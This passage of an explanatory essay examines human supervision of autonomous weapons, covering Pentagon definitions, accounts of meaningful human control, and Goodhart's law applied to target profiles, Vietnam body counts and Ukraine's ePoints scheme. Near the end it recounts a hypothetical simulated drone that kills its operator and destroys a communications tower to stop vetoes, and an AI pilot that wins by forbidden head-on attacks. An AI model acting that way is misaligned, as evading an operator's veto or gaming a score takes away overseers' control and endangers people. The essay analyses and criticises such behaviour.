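# Human supervision of autonomous weapons in open environments, and the risk that it becomes a formality

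## What autonomous weapons are and what it means to supervise one

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Software compares readings from the weapon's sensors (radar, cameras, radio receivers) with a stored description of a target, and the weapon attacks when the match is close enough. Such weapons were in use before the debate about them began. Warships have carried automatic guns to shoot down incoming missiles since about 1980, and since the early 1990s Israel has had a drone that homes in on radar stations.

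Interest in autonomous weapons has grown because of drones. Drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, and most of them depend on a radio link to a pilot, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS. Jamming, hills or distance can cut that link. A weapon that finds and hits its target on its own doesn't need one. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, gives much the same reason for wanting such weapons.

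Amoroso and Tamburrini note in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council have told arms-control talks in Geneva that humans must stay involved to some extent. This commits them to little, because a state can keep humans involved by putting a person in front of a screen. How much that person can do depends on how predictable the weapon is, how many seconds an attack takes and how many weapons the person supervises at once. If those conditions are bad enough, the supervisor is a formality, trained and officially responsible but unable to change anything.

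### One engagement from start to finish

US forces divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means locating and identifying the object, "target" is the step where someone decides, and "engage" means attack. The Department of Defense (2018) uses this sequence in its joint doctrine for targets that turn up at short notice. The wording goes back to October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the Air Force, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything that moves on the Earth's surface. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the line became an unofficial slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later.

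Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to search a valley for an enemy air-defence radar. Before takeoff, people have already chosen the valley, the hours of the search and the target profile, which is the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a sign of a lawful target. Then:

1. Find. The drone's receiver picks up a radar signal. Nobody has to do anything at this point; the human contribution was the choice of where and when to search.
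2. Identify. Software compares the signal with the profile. A person who sees the same data can add what the profile leaves out, for instance that a friendly unit moved a similar radar into the next valley overnight.
3. Track. The drone follows the radar, perhaps while it drives off on the back of a truck. A supervisor can use this time to look at what surrounds the target.
4. Decide. Is this object worth attacking now, with this warhead, given who is nearby? A person can approve, refuse or wait.
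5. Attack. The drone dives. If the radio link holds and the designers built in an abort command, a person can still call it off for a few seconds.
6. Assess. Somebody checks what the drone hit. That comes too late for this target, but in time to ground the other drones, correct the profile or open an investigation.

In an ordinary drone strike in Ukraine, people still fill most of these roles. CSIS counts three to six people for a single drone hitting a single target, such as a pilot, an operator watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, a payload engineer, and a commander who decides whether to strike. Automation can replace them one step at a time. The early steps cause little dispute because software that only finds and tracks targets leaves the choice to a person. The dispute is over automating identification and the decision to strike, since a weapon that does both has selected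 its own target.

Having people at every step does not guarantee a good result either. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the timings of a strike in Baghdad on April 7, 2003. Saddam Hussein was reportedly sighted at about 2 p.m. A B-1 bomber changed course for the location at 2:48, and by 3:00 the strike had left a large crater. Hussein survived, and US soldiers captured him that December. The crew hit the intended target. The weak step was identification, which the crew could hardly have redone in the twelve minutes they had.

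The time available for these decisions varies. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, separates deliberate targeting, where there is time to put the target into a plan, from dynamic targeting, where the target appears too late for that. Analysts, lawyers and a commander make most of the decisions in deliberate targeting before anything takes off, but in dynamic targeting they make them while the target is in view and may be about to leave. The doctrine warns against equating this distinction with the one between fixed and mobile targets, since planners can schedule an attack on a moving target, and a bridge can become an urgent target in an afternoon. A weapon that searches an area for whatever targets turn up is doing dynamic targeting, with software in place of the people who would normally do it.

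The U.S. Air Force also distinguishes a target's physical features from its function, which shows why identification is hard to delegate to a machine. Sensors detect physical features, but function, meaning what the target does for the enemy, often can't be observed directly. Working it out can take speculation and a good deal of reasoning. For example, a truck full of shells may give the same heat and radar return as a truck full of flour, and only its load makes it a lawful target.

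### Who selects the target

Most of the debate now uses definitions from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that the White House ordered the Pentagon to update in June 2026. The categories depend on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, not on the weapon's technical sophistication, as the Congressional Research Service stresses. A simple drone that homes in on radars can therefore count as autonomous, while a far more sophisticated one that waits for a person's approval does not.

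Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a type of autonomous weapon designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it doesn't need their input to fire. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer to impact by itself.

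Whether a weapon counts as autonomous therefore depends on what an operator has to do to "select" a group of targets. The Department of Defense gives examples (a particular flight of enemy aircraft, a particular formation of tanks, a particular flotilla) and rules out a general class of target or a model of tank. A missile fired at the tank column on the river road is therefore semi-autonomous, even if its seeker chooses which tank to hit. The same missile, unmodified, is an autonomous weapon if it is fired into the same district to search for any tank of that model.

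Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case that falls between the two. A drone swarm sets off for a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive has no rule on whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one. An operator selected those tanks, but the software must now work out which tanks they were, and a tank from another unit in the same wood may look no different. The operator's selection now has very little effect on what the swarm attacks, so "autonomous" seems the more accurate word.

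Some of the boundaries are policy choices. The directive does not apply to mines, though a landmine arguably meets the definition because, once laid, it goes off under whoever steps on it with no operator involved. For years, Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". No weapon then in existence fit that description, so a promise never to build autonomous weapons would have ruled out very little. A House of Lords committee called the definition out of step with everyone else's, as Amoroso and Tamburrini recount.

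The older "loop" terms correspond fairly well to the directive's terms. The table below shows how the Congressional Research Service pairs them, and the last column adds the difference that matters most in practice.

| Directive 3000.09 | Loop term | If the operator does nothing after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | In the loop | No attack on any target the operator has not selected |
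| Operator-supervised autonomous | On the loop | The attack goes ahead |
| Autonomous, without supervision | Out of the loop | The attack goes ahead, and nobody is placed to stop it |

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a paper on AI systems in general, put that last column at the centre of their account. With a person in the loop, the process yields no result until that person contributes. With a person on the loop, the process runs by default, but the person can divert it. A well-known scale of automation treats these as neighbouring levels, one where the computer acts if the human approves and the next where the human has a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux object that the two differ in kind, because if the operator faints, only the second process continues.

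They add a third arrangement, in which someone sets limits beforehand and does not watch at all. Their example is a car's automatic emergency brake, which acts too fast for any driver to correct, although a person may be able to adjust the distance at which it triggers. They also note that the labels depend on which decision is being considered. An officer who orders the launch of a radar-hunting drone is a gate for the launch, because the drone cannot fly without the order, but has no role in choosing which radar it hits.

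A person "in the loop" may have less control than the term suggests. Under Baum and Laux's definition, a mandatory sign-off is still a gate however routine it has become, so an operator who approves every target within a second is fully in the loop. The Congressional Research Service puts some "fire and forget" missiles in the same category, though the person who fires one may have no way to call it back after launch. The loop terms describe only a person's place in a process, and Baum and Laux say that the right position does little without the capacity, information and authority to go with it.

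### Harpy, Patriot, Altius

The Israeli Harpy drone is the clearest example of a weapon with the human out of the loop. Its operators launch it towards an area where they expect air defences. It circles until it detects radar emissions that match its target profile, then dives on the source. A newer version can stay in the air for up to nine hours. Just Security calls the original arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's test. The narrow target profile makes the Harpy less likely to attack civilian equipment, since very few civilians have air-defence radars. But its radar receiver can't detect what is next to the target, and a mobile radar that was on empty ground at launch may be beside a hospital four hours later.

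The Patriot, a US system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, can operate with its crew in the loop or on the loop. In semi-automatic mode, the crew must order each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever it classifies as a threat unless the crew intervenes. Automatic mode is faster, which matters because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. But the crew has to notice a wrong classification in that same short time, and in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft.

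The Altius is harder to classify. The American company Anduril builds these drones and links them through its Lattice software, which lets them recognise and track targets and hunt in groups. Anduril advertises "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". It has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop, meaning that the drone can run the whole cycle while a person watches. But Just Security reports that Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on each target, which puts the person in the loop. This is the maker's account of its own product and should be treated with some caution. If it is accurate, the Altius can act as an autonomous weapon but is used as a semi-autonomous one because of design settings and standing procedure.

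An outsider therefore cannot tell a weapon's category by looking at it, and its owner may be able to change the category without building anything new. The Turkish Kargu-2 is one disputed case. A 2021 UN report described its use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, with no data link between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that it had attacked autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. Reports on Russia's V2U drone are also uncertain. Just Security writes that it can reportedly find, select and hit targets without an operator. CSIS writes in one place that nobody has yet fielded a weapon with true autonomy from start to finish, though the V2U comes closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

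CSIS also argues that people focus too much on the munition itself. Software now fuses the sensor feeds, assigns the targets and directs whole groups of drones, and CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include that software as well as the munition. The argument has some merit, because a supervisor who watches one drone closely may be watching the part of the system where the fewest decisions are left to make.

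### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The loop terms describe a person's place in the system. The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate as a demand for more than that. It had appeared in writing on robotic warfare a decade before Article 36, a British campaign group on weapons law, made it a slogan in April 2013. The group was responding to a defence minister, Lord Astor, who had just assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". Two years earlier, his ministry's doctrine had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and judged this "entirely legal" provided the system assessed the rules of war properly. In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 compared the two statements and concluded that the minister's promise needed to be defined.

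In a Commons debate that June (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013), a minister replied for the government that with defensive weapons that have automatic modes, "there is always a person involved in setting the parameters". Article 36 had addressed this argument two months earlier. Nobody imagines a weapon for which humans set no parameters, so every weapon passes that test, including the ones people worry about.

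Article 36 set three requirements for human control, which apply to each individual attack. First, operators and planners need to know what is in the target area, why the system has proposed this object, what the mission is for, and what immediate and longer-term effects the weapon will have there. Second, a human must start the attack by a positive action. Third, those who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows. One attack may include several objects, but once a weapon is carrying out multiple attacks that each need their own timely consideration, humans no longer have control in Article 36's sense. In a later briefing, the group wrote that control has to be more than a person "pressing a button when instructed by a computer" (Article 36, 2015).

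This was stricter than British policy, but it did not reject all automatic fire. Article 36 acknowledged the argument that ship-mounted anti-missile guns and certain munitions with built-in sensors are acceptable because the operator understands what the sensor reacts to and controls where, or for how long, it is switched on. It objected that nobody had worked out how tight those limits must be.

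The phrase "meaningful human control" spread partly because it lost its more precise half. *Considering How Meaningful Human Control Might Move the Discussion Forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks" and using the rest to mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, or over each attack. These meanings differ widely. A state controls a weapon system by buying it, testing it and ordering its launch, but it can do all of this without controlling the particular attack that kills someone.

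In the United States, Directive 3000.09 instead requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control, and that the appropriate level can differ from one weapon or setting to another. A commander who sends out a radar-hunting drone for good reasons, over a well-chosen area, could satisfy that standard. The same commander would have trouble meeting Article 36's standard unless everything the drone does over the following hours counts as one attack.

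### Three accounts of what makes control meaningful

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American security analysts, offered an influential answer in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They named three components. The first is that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. The second is that operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the action is lawful. The third is that designers have built and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that control over its use is effective. Horowitz and Scharre based their standard on existing practice. Gunners and bomber crews have never known exactly where a shell or bomb would land, and it would be strange for a standard to condemn most weapons of the past century. The third component is the main addition to Article 36's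 list, and it places part of control in testing and training, before the attack.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers of technology Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven drew two conditions for such control from a theory of moral responsibility. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires that any outcome can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understood what the system could do and their own responsibility for it.

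A drone that breaks off its dive when a child walks into view, because its operators would want it to, tracks their reasons even if nobody is watching. A drone that carries on fails this tracking condition, even if an operator has a finger on the abort key. This account distinguishes control from presence more clearly than any other, and it explains what is wrong with a bored supervisor. But it is hard to show that a given weapon meets the condition, because the reasons that might count against an attack in a town are open-ended and any test covers only a sample of them.

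Amoroso and Tamburrini, an international lawyer and a philosopher writing for a committee of academics critical of armed robots, doubt that one formula can serve. They give human control three jobs: to act as a fail-safe against unlawful attacks, to keep someone accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives. How much control those jobs need depends, they argue, on what the mission is, where it takes place and how the weapon works. They grade control on a scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

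- L1: a human selects the target and starts the attack.
- L2: a program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
- L3: a program selects the target and a human must approve it.
- L4: a program selects and attacks while a human watches and can override it.
- L5: a program selects and attacks on the basis of goals set at the start, with no further human part.

The default is L1 or L2. States could agree to exceptions that allow L3 for targets that planners have already chosen, or for a simple setting where a human confirms that no civilians are present, and L4 for defending occupied sites and vehicles, as with Israel's Iron Dome. L5 is not allowed. Loitering, learned behaviour and swarming are all reasons for more human control. Under this scheme, the Dutch government's view that a commander exercises control by planning the mission well is too lax for a weapon searching a populated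 area for targets of opportunity. A flat ban on letting machines select targets is too strict, because it would cover missile defences that hardly anyone objects to.

Harpy does not meet this scheme's requirements. An Altius whose operator approves each target is at L3 and would also need an exception. Approving a machine's choice of target gives a person less control than choosing the target, though much official language treats the two as equal. The US government also holds that the right level of control varies with the weapon and its use, so the disagreement is about who decides. The Pentagon leaves the decision to its own officials and commanders, while Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to agree on every exception in advance. That would be difficult, since states have not yet agreed on a definition in their talks.

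### Five tests, and the environments that make them hard

With the vocabulary removed, most of these accounts ask similar things of the person in charge. Five questions cover most of it, and they serve as tests from here on:

1. Does the person understand the system, including what its sensors respond to and how it goes wrong?
2. Does the person know the situation around the target as it is now?
3. Does the person have time to think before the attack happens?
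4. Does the person have the power to stop it, both technically and under orders?
5. Does the person answer for the result?

The requirement that a supervisor understand the weapon comes mainly from Horowitz and Scharre's demand for testing and training. Knowledge of the situation and time to consider it come from Article 36. Amoroso and Tamburrini's fail-safe requires the power to stop an attack. Answering for the result is the accountability that nearly everyone asks for and that tracing is meant to establish. Tracking fits least well because it is a property of the machine, but it is relevant to understanding, since a person can hardly understand a weapon whose behaviour bears no relation to reasons a person would recognise.

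A supervisor can pass some of these tests and fail others, and passing one does not make up for failing another. A Patriot crew in automatic mode has the power to stop a shot but may not have the time. Harpy's operators have as much time as they want before launch but little influence afterwards. Someone who has an approve button but sees only a grainy picture has power without the knowledge to use it well. A person who answers for the result but fails every other test is a particular problem, because the arrangement looks like responsibility to outsiders.

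The difficulty of the tests depends heavily on the place. An open environment is one whose people, objects and enemy behaviour cannot be listed in advance. Engineers who lay a fenced, mapped and guarded minefield can say more or less completely what might enter it: enemy vehicles trying to break through and enemy soldiers trying to clear a path. The open sea far from shipping lanes is also predictable, because it has few objects, most of them large and metal, and almost nothing but a missile flies low and very fast towards a warship. A town is an open environment, with ambulances, delivery vans, children with toy guns, soldiers trying to surrender, and an enemy who has learned what the sensors detect and parks vehicles to evade them. Britain's defence ministry drew the same contrast in the 2011 doctrine that Article 36 criticised. It judged that some autonomy was probably already achievable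 against easily distinguished targets in uncluttered surroundings, but that this would be of little help in crowded cities and coastal waters.

Openness depends on more than clutter. An empty desert is also open if there is an inventive enemy in it, and a closed setting can become open over time, as minefields have where wars ended, fences fell down and farmers came back. In a closed setting, a person can pass most of the five tests before launch, because what they know then will still be true when the weapon fires. In an open one, that knowledge starts to go out of date at takeoff. After nine hours over a town, it may be of very little use unless someone has updated it during the flight. Programming the weapon to return after one hour would prevent such a long gap.

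## Goodhart's law and the stand-ins used for military goals

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that nobody can measure directly. A weapon's target profile is a proxy, since no sensor can measure whether an object is a lawful target. Armed forces use proxies for many other things, such as counting enemy dead to gauge whether they are winning, or putting a person at a console to make sure that somebody exercises judgment. They can hardly avoid using proxies, and many work well until people start to rely on them heavily.

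Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on monetary policy, in which the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it to control events. For example, a central bank may notice that the money supply has moved with inflation for years. Once the bank uses the money supply to guide policy, banks and borrowers change what they do, and the money supply stops moving with inflation. The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's "tend to" is safer, since many measures remain informative after they become targets.

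### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, each of which has a counterpart in a weapon that uses sensors to pick its targets.

Regressional Goodhart happens because an imperfect proxy is partly noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest person available is probably not the best player. A weapon's match score likewise depends on rain, blur and the angle of view as well as on the object, so the highest score is probably due partly to luck.

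Extremal Goodhart happens when selection reaches cases so unusual that the old relationship between the stand-in and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for. If a classifier has learned to recognise tanks from photographs of tanks in open fields, using it in a city is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. A drone that uses the classifier to scan thousands of objects and attack the best match adds a Goodhart effect, because some of the highest scores may come from objects unlike anything in the training photographs.

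Causal Goodhart comes from the user's own interventions. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who relies on a model of wind speeds and builds so many windmills that they slow the wind. In a hypothetical military version, most vehicles on a district's roads after midnight belong to fighters, so an army treats night driving as a sign of a fighter. The army then closes the roads by day, and farmers start driving at night too. Night driving was correlated with being a fighter but didn't cause it, and the army's order broke that correlation.

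Some writers use the term more loosely, for any selection on a feature that merely correlates with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training AI models hard against an imperfect score, uses it this way. If long answers are often good only because informative answers run long, selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would class this as regressional or extremal, because nobody has changed the causes. For a weapon, the mistake matters more than its label. Fighters may tend to visit a certain house or phone a certain number, but under the law of armed conflict a person becomes a lawful target through their role or conduct in the fighting.

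Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with different aims. An enemy who learns what the sensors respond to can change how its vehicles look or use decoys. The other party can also be on one's own side. *Goodhart's Law* (2022), from the US defence research organisation CNA, retells the story of British officials in India who paid a bounty for cobra skins until people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant call the event "supposed", and it may never have happened, but such a bounty does give people a reason to breed cobras.

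### How far a high score overstates

The regressional case is simple enough to work out. Write S for the score, V for the true value and N for the noise:

S = V + N

Suppose V and N are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variances, and a candidate target scores 3. What is the best estimate of V? The two quantities have identical distributions and add up to 3, so there is no reason to credit either with more of the total, and each has an expected value of 1.5. With unequal variances the general formula is:

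E[V | S = s] = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(N))

If the noise has three times the variance of the true value, the same candidate has an expected value of only 0.75. The noise still averages zero across all candidates, but it is positive on average among those picked for their high scores, so an unbiased sensor can give biased results.

Searching more objects widens the gap. With both variances set to 1, the highest score averages about 3.5 among 100 objects and about 5.4 among 10,000. On average, half of that score is noise, so the overstatement grows from about 1.8 to about 2.7.

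The top scorer is still the best bet among the candidates, but its score can mislead when someone compares it with a fixed standard. Suppose that, given the civilians nearby, only a military value of 2 or more would justify the strike. A score of 3 looks sufficient, but the expected value is only 1.5. Discounting the score before deciding corrects for this, so *Embedded Agency* treats this variant as the easiest to beat. However, the discount depends on the variance of the noise, and nobody has a good estimate of that in an open environment.

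The arithmetic also assumes that very large errors are very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum with other distributions. With normally distributed noise, the effect stays weak. If the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and value move in opposite directions among the top scores, so requiring a higher score selects worse targets. A classifier might behave like this if its errors are usually small but it occasionally labels a greenhouse as a missile launcher with very high confidence. A supervisor who checked only the low-confidence cases and approved the rest would miss the worst mistakes.

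### Counting the dead in Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam had no front line to push forward, so they judged progress largely by counting enemy dead. General William Westmoreland's strategy was attrition, killing enemy soldiers faster than their side could replace them, so the body count made some sense as a proxy. But officers' careers came to depend on it, and the units that did the counting benefited from a high count.

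Units inflated their body counts and could count dead civilians as guerrillas. In Operation Speedy Express, from December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported nearly 11,000 enemy dead in the Mekong Delta but captured only 748 weapons. The Army's inspector general later estimated that there were between 5,000 and 7,000 civilian casualties. When Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed Army generals who had served in Vietnam, 61 percent of respondents said the body count was often inflated, and only 2 percent thought it was a valid measure of progress.

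Even an accurate body count would have been a poor measure of who was winning, because North Vietnam kept finding replacements and accepted losses that American planners had expected to make it give up.

### Ukraine's points scheme

Ukraine has tried to solve the counting problem with video. Its Army of Drones Bonus scheme, usually called ePoints, began in August 2024, according to National Security Journal's *We Discovered How Ukraine is ‘Gamifying’ Its Drone War Against Russia*. Units upload footage of their strikes to DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield software. Analysts at Brave1, a government defence-technology agency, check the footage and award points, which the units spend on drones and other equipment in an online market. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026).

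Officials now classify the point values, but some are public. The BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* reported that units earned 40 points for destroying a tank, 20 for damaging one and up to 50 for a rocket launcher, and that the reward for killing a soldier had risen from 2 points to 6. When Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement* was published, a tank still earned 40 points but killing a soldier earned 12, so a unit needed four kills to match one tank instead of seven. One analyst told the BBC that a capture earns ten times as much as a kill, partly because prisoners are useful in exchanges.

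The *Updated e-Points system* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence added snipers, helicopter crews and mobile air-defence groups to the list, and introduced a multiplier for innovative use of unmanned systems. Units also earn points for laying mines, logistics, evacuation and reconnaissance, according to Focus' *Уп'ятеро більше мотивації*. In December 2026 the ministry set the reward for shooting down Russia's new jet-powered attack drones at five times the reward for ordinary propeller-driven ones. Glavcom's *Військовим збільшать винагороду в системі єБали за ураження реактивних дронів* (2026) reports that the change should encourage units to use interceptor drones and autonomous turrets. The points therefore affect how much units automate as well as what they shoot at.

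Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the scheme and is now defence minister, said that raising the reward for soldiers "paid off", according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026). Averre's *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (2026) reports that monthly drone hits rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 257,264 in October. But a hit means only that the drone reached its target, and Goodhart's law would lead us to expect a rising count whether or not the war was going better. The Philadelphia Inquirer also links Russia's heavy losses to its mass infantry assaults, and notes that the losses tend to rise in months with little foliage to hide in.

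The aim behind the count is close to Westmoreland's. In January 2026 President Zelensky called about 50,000 Russian losses a month the "optimal level", because that would exceed the reinforcements Russia can send. The count may be a closer proxy for the goal this time, since Fedorov said in May that for five months running Russia had lost more troops than it could mobilise. But The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes two analysts, Franz-Stefan Gady, who doubts that Russia will run out of men, and Michael Kofman, who says that killing infantry alone will not win the war.

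Goodhart's law predicts some of the soldiers' complaints. One soldier told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some attacked vehicles already out of action to earn more points. Hitting a stranded tank again can be good tactics, because the enemy may tow it away and repair it, so the footage often won't show whether the unit wanted points or had a tactical reason. In dev.ua's *With the weight of ePoints*, Vitaliy Deynega, who founded a large military charity, points out that no unit earns points for keeping the Russians from outflanking the city of Pokrovsk, and complains that a table of coefficients now sets priorities in place of the commander. He also doubted that the state could supply all the drones that units had earned. UNN's *Payments under the ePoints program are delayed* reported that in September 2026 the ministry admitted delays in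 paying manufacturers and attributed them to refinancing procedures.

Al-Majdalani (2026), in *Gamified War in Ukraine*, cites Goodhart's law and expects the scheme to lead to duplicate kills and neglect of work that scores badly. The argument is based on incentives and includes no measurements. However, in *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’*, one commander says that orders sometimes require low-scoring targets and that the task comes before the points, and another says that the competition stops as soon as the Russians launch an offensive. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but so far only a few complaints support the claim that gaming is widespread. The scheme looks better designed than the body count, because people outside the unit check each claim and the ministry revises the point values as the war changes.

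Video is better evidence that a strike happened than that it was right. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes one submission in which a Russian soldier sees the drone at the last moment, throws his hands above his head and starts to run. A clip from a surveillance drone then shows his body in a field. The videos are good evidence that he died, but it is much harder to tell from them whether he was surrendering or panicking, and the lawfulness of the strike depends on which it was.

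Developers also use the footage to train target-recognition software. Avengers Labs, an AI-training platform from the team behind DELTA, holds about five million annotated battlefield images, most of them from DELTA. Averre reports that Britain and Denmark have negotiated access. If the points influence which objects units chase and film, they also influence what the next generation of weapons is trained to recognise. Kofman warned in Defense One (2024) that strike videos are a biased sample, because even the least successful units will probably show their most successful strikes. An archive built this way may contain few examples of objects that pilots looked at and rightly left alone, which a classifier needs to avoid false positives.

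### A simulated dogfight and a drone that killed nobody

In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams had built AI pilots for a simulated F-16. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot in all five of their fights. The competition measured success at one-on-one gunfights in a simulator, and Heron's software won many of them by flying straight at its opponent and firing just before the two aircraft passed. Air Force training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because of the risk of collision. The simulator also gave the software the other aircraft's exact position, which real sensors don't provide.

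DARPA began flying AI pilots in a real aircraft, a modified F-16, in December 2022. In 2023, that aircraft fought practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board. This required more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Although the five-nil score was a good measure of the simulated contest, it was a poor guide to how much work remained.

The best-known example of a weapon maximizing its score is hypothetical. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. Its operator sometimes refused permission to attack, which kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the refusals. News outlets reported this as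 a test, but the Air Force denied running one, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

The story is therefore no evidence of how any drone behaves. Its reasoning holds only if the software learns from a reward that counts only destroyed sites, can work out that the operator is blocking strikes, and has some way to attack the operator. The radar-hunting Harpy meets none of these conditions. The story's point about rewards does apply to ordinary armed forces. If a reward counts only destroyed targets, every veto takes away a chance to earn it, for people as well as software. A drone unit that gets its equipment in exchange for confirmed hits loses a chance to earn more each time a supervisor refuses a strike.

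### Does a target classifier optimise anything?

Someone could accept all of this about drone crews and simulated pilots and still object that it misdescribes the weapon. On this view, a finished target classifier is a fixed function that turns sensor readings into a score, and it does not try to raise that score. If it mistakes a tractor for a tank, that is an ordinary error whose frequency engineers can measure, and calling it Goodhart's law explains nothing.

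The objection is right about the classifier, but somebody also sets a threshold, and the weapon attacks what scores above it. Manheim and Garrabrant define selection in the same way, as a decision-maker permitting every state whose proxy value is at least some number c. That is enough to produce regressional and extremal effects, even if the machine has no goals of its own.

The people who design, use and fight against the classifier also optimise. Designers try many versions and keep the one with the best test result. That result then overstates how good the version is, for the same reason that a target's score of 3 overstates its value. Units learn which settings bring them confirmed hits. The enemy examines captured drones and changes its camouflage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* suggests that the strong form of the law may apply to almost any algorithm that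 operates in a complex environment and changes it, even one without machine learning.

One way to tell the two kinds of error apart is to check whether mistakes become more common as people rely more on the measure. A camera that misreads one vehicle in fifty in fog will probably do the same next month, and a better camera would fix that. If misreadings become more common because the enemy has started exploiting them, a better camera helps only until the enemy adapts again.

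The objection is strongest in a closed environment, such as that of an anti-missile gun on a ship far from land. Engineers can set the gun's threshold using recordings that resemble what it will encounter, and can check what share of the objects above the threshold were missiles. That share includes the regressional effect, because they calculated it from selected objects. If nobody retunes the gun to improve a statistic, and attackers can't easily make a missile look like something else, the gun should make mistakes at about the measured rate. Most of these conditions would not last long in a town at war.

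### A person as a proxy for judgment

Goodhart's law applies to supervision too. Governments say they want human judgment over the use of force. Judgment is hard to observe, so they may be tempted to require something an inspector can check instead, such as an operator at a console or a name in a log. These were once fairly good proxies, because a gunner who aimed by eye had to at least look at the target before firing. But a gunner can be present without having looked at the target when software finds it and aims the weapon.

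Manheim and Garrabrant describe a form of causal Goodhart called metric manipulation, in which someone changes the measure directly without affecting the goal. Their example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which teaches the pupils nothing. A ministry does much the same if it adds an operator to satisfy a rule but gives that person no time or useful information. The ministry needn't be acting in bad faith. A one-second approval still counts as having a human in the loop, and it suits both the commander, who wants faster strikes, and the manufacturer, who wants to sell a system that needs fewer staff.

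The extremal variant of Goodhart's law also applies here. When a crew handled a few engagements a day, an operator's presence may have been a good sign that the operator was exercising judgment. That experience is weak evidence that the same arrangement works when one person handles hundreds, because the conditions that made presence informative no longer hold.

Requiring a human operator still has some value. A weapon that needs approval cannot fire while the operator is absent, and the operator may refuse even when everyone expects approval. Rule-makers could also require more than presence, such as a minimum time per decision, but that would be another proxy, because an operator who must take ten seconds over each approval could just wait for the button to unlock.

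## Why test results do not tell a supervisor what a weapon will do

A person supervising a weapon needs to know how often it will be wrong where it is flying, but usually has only a figure from a test, which can be very different. Weather, terrain and the enemy cause part of the difference, but most of a weapon's alarms can be false even when its software performs exactly as it did in testing.

### From training images to a box on a screen

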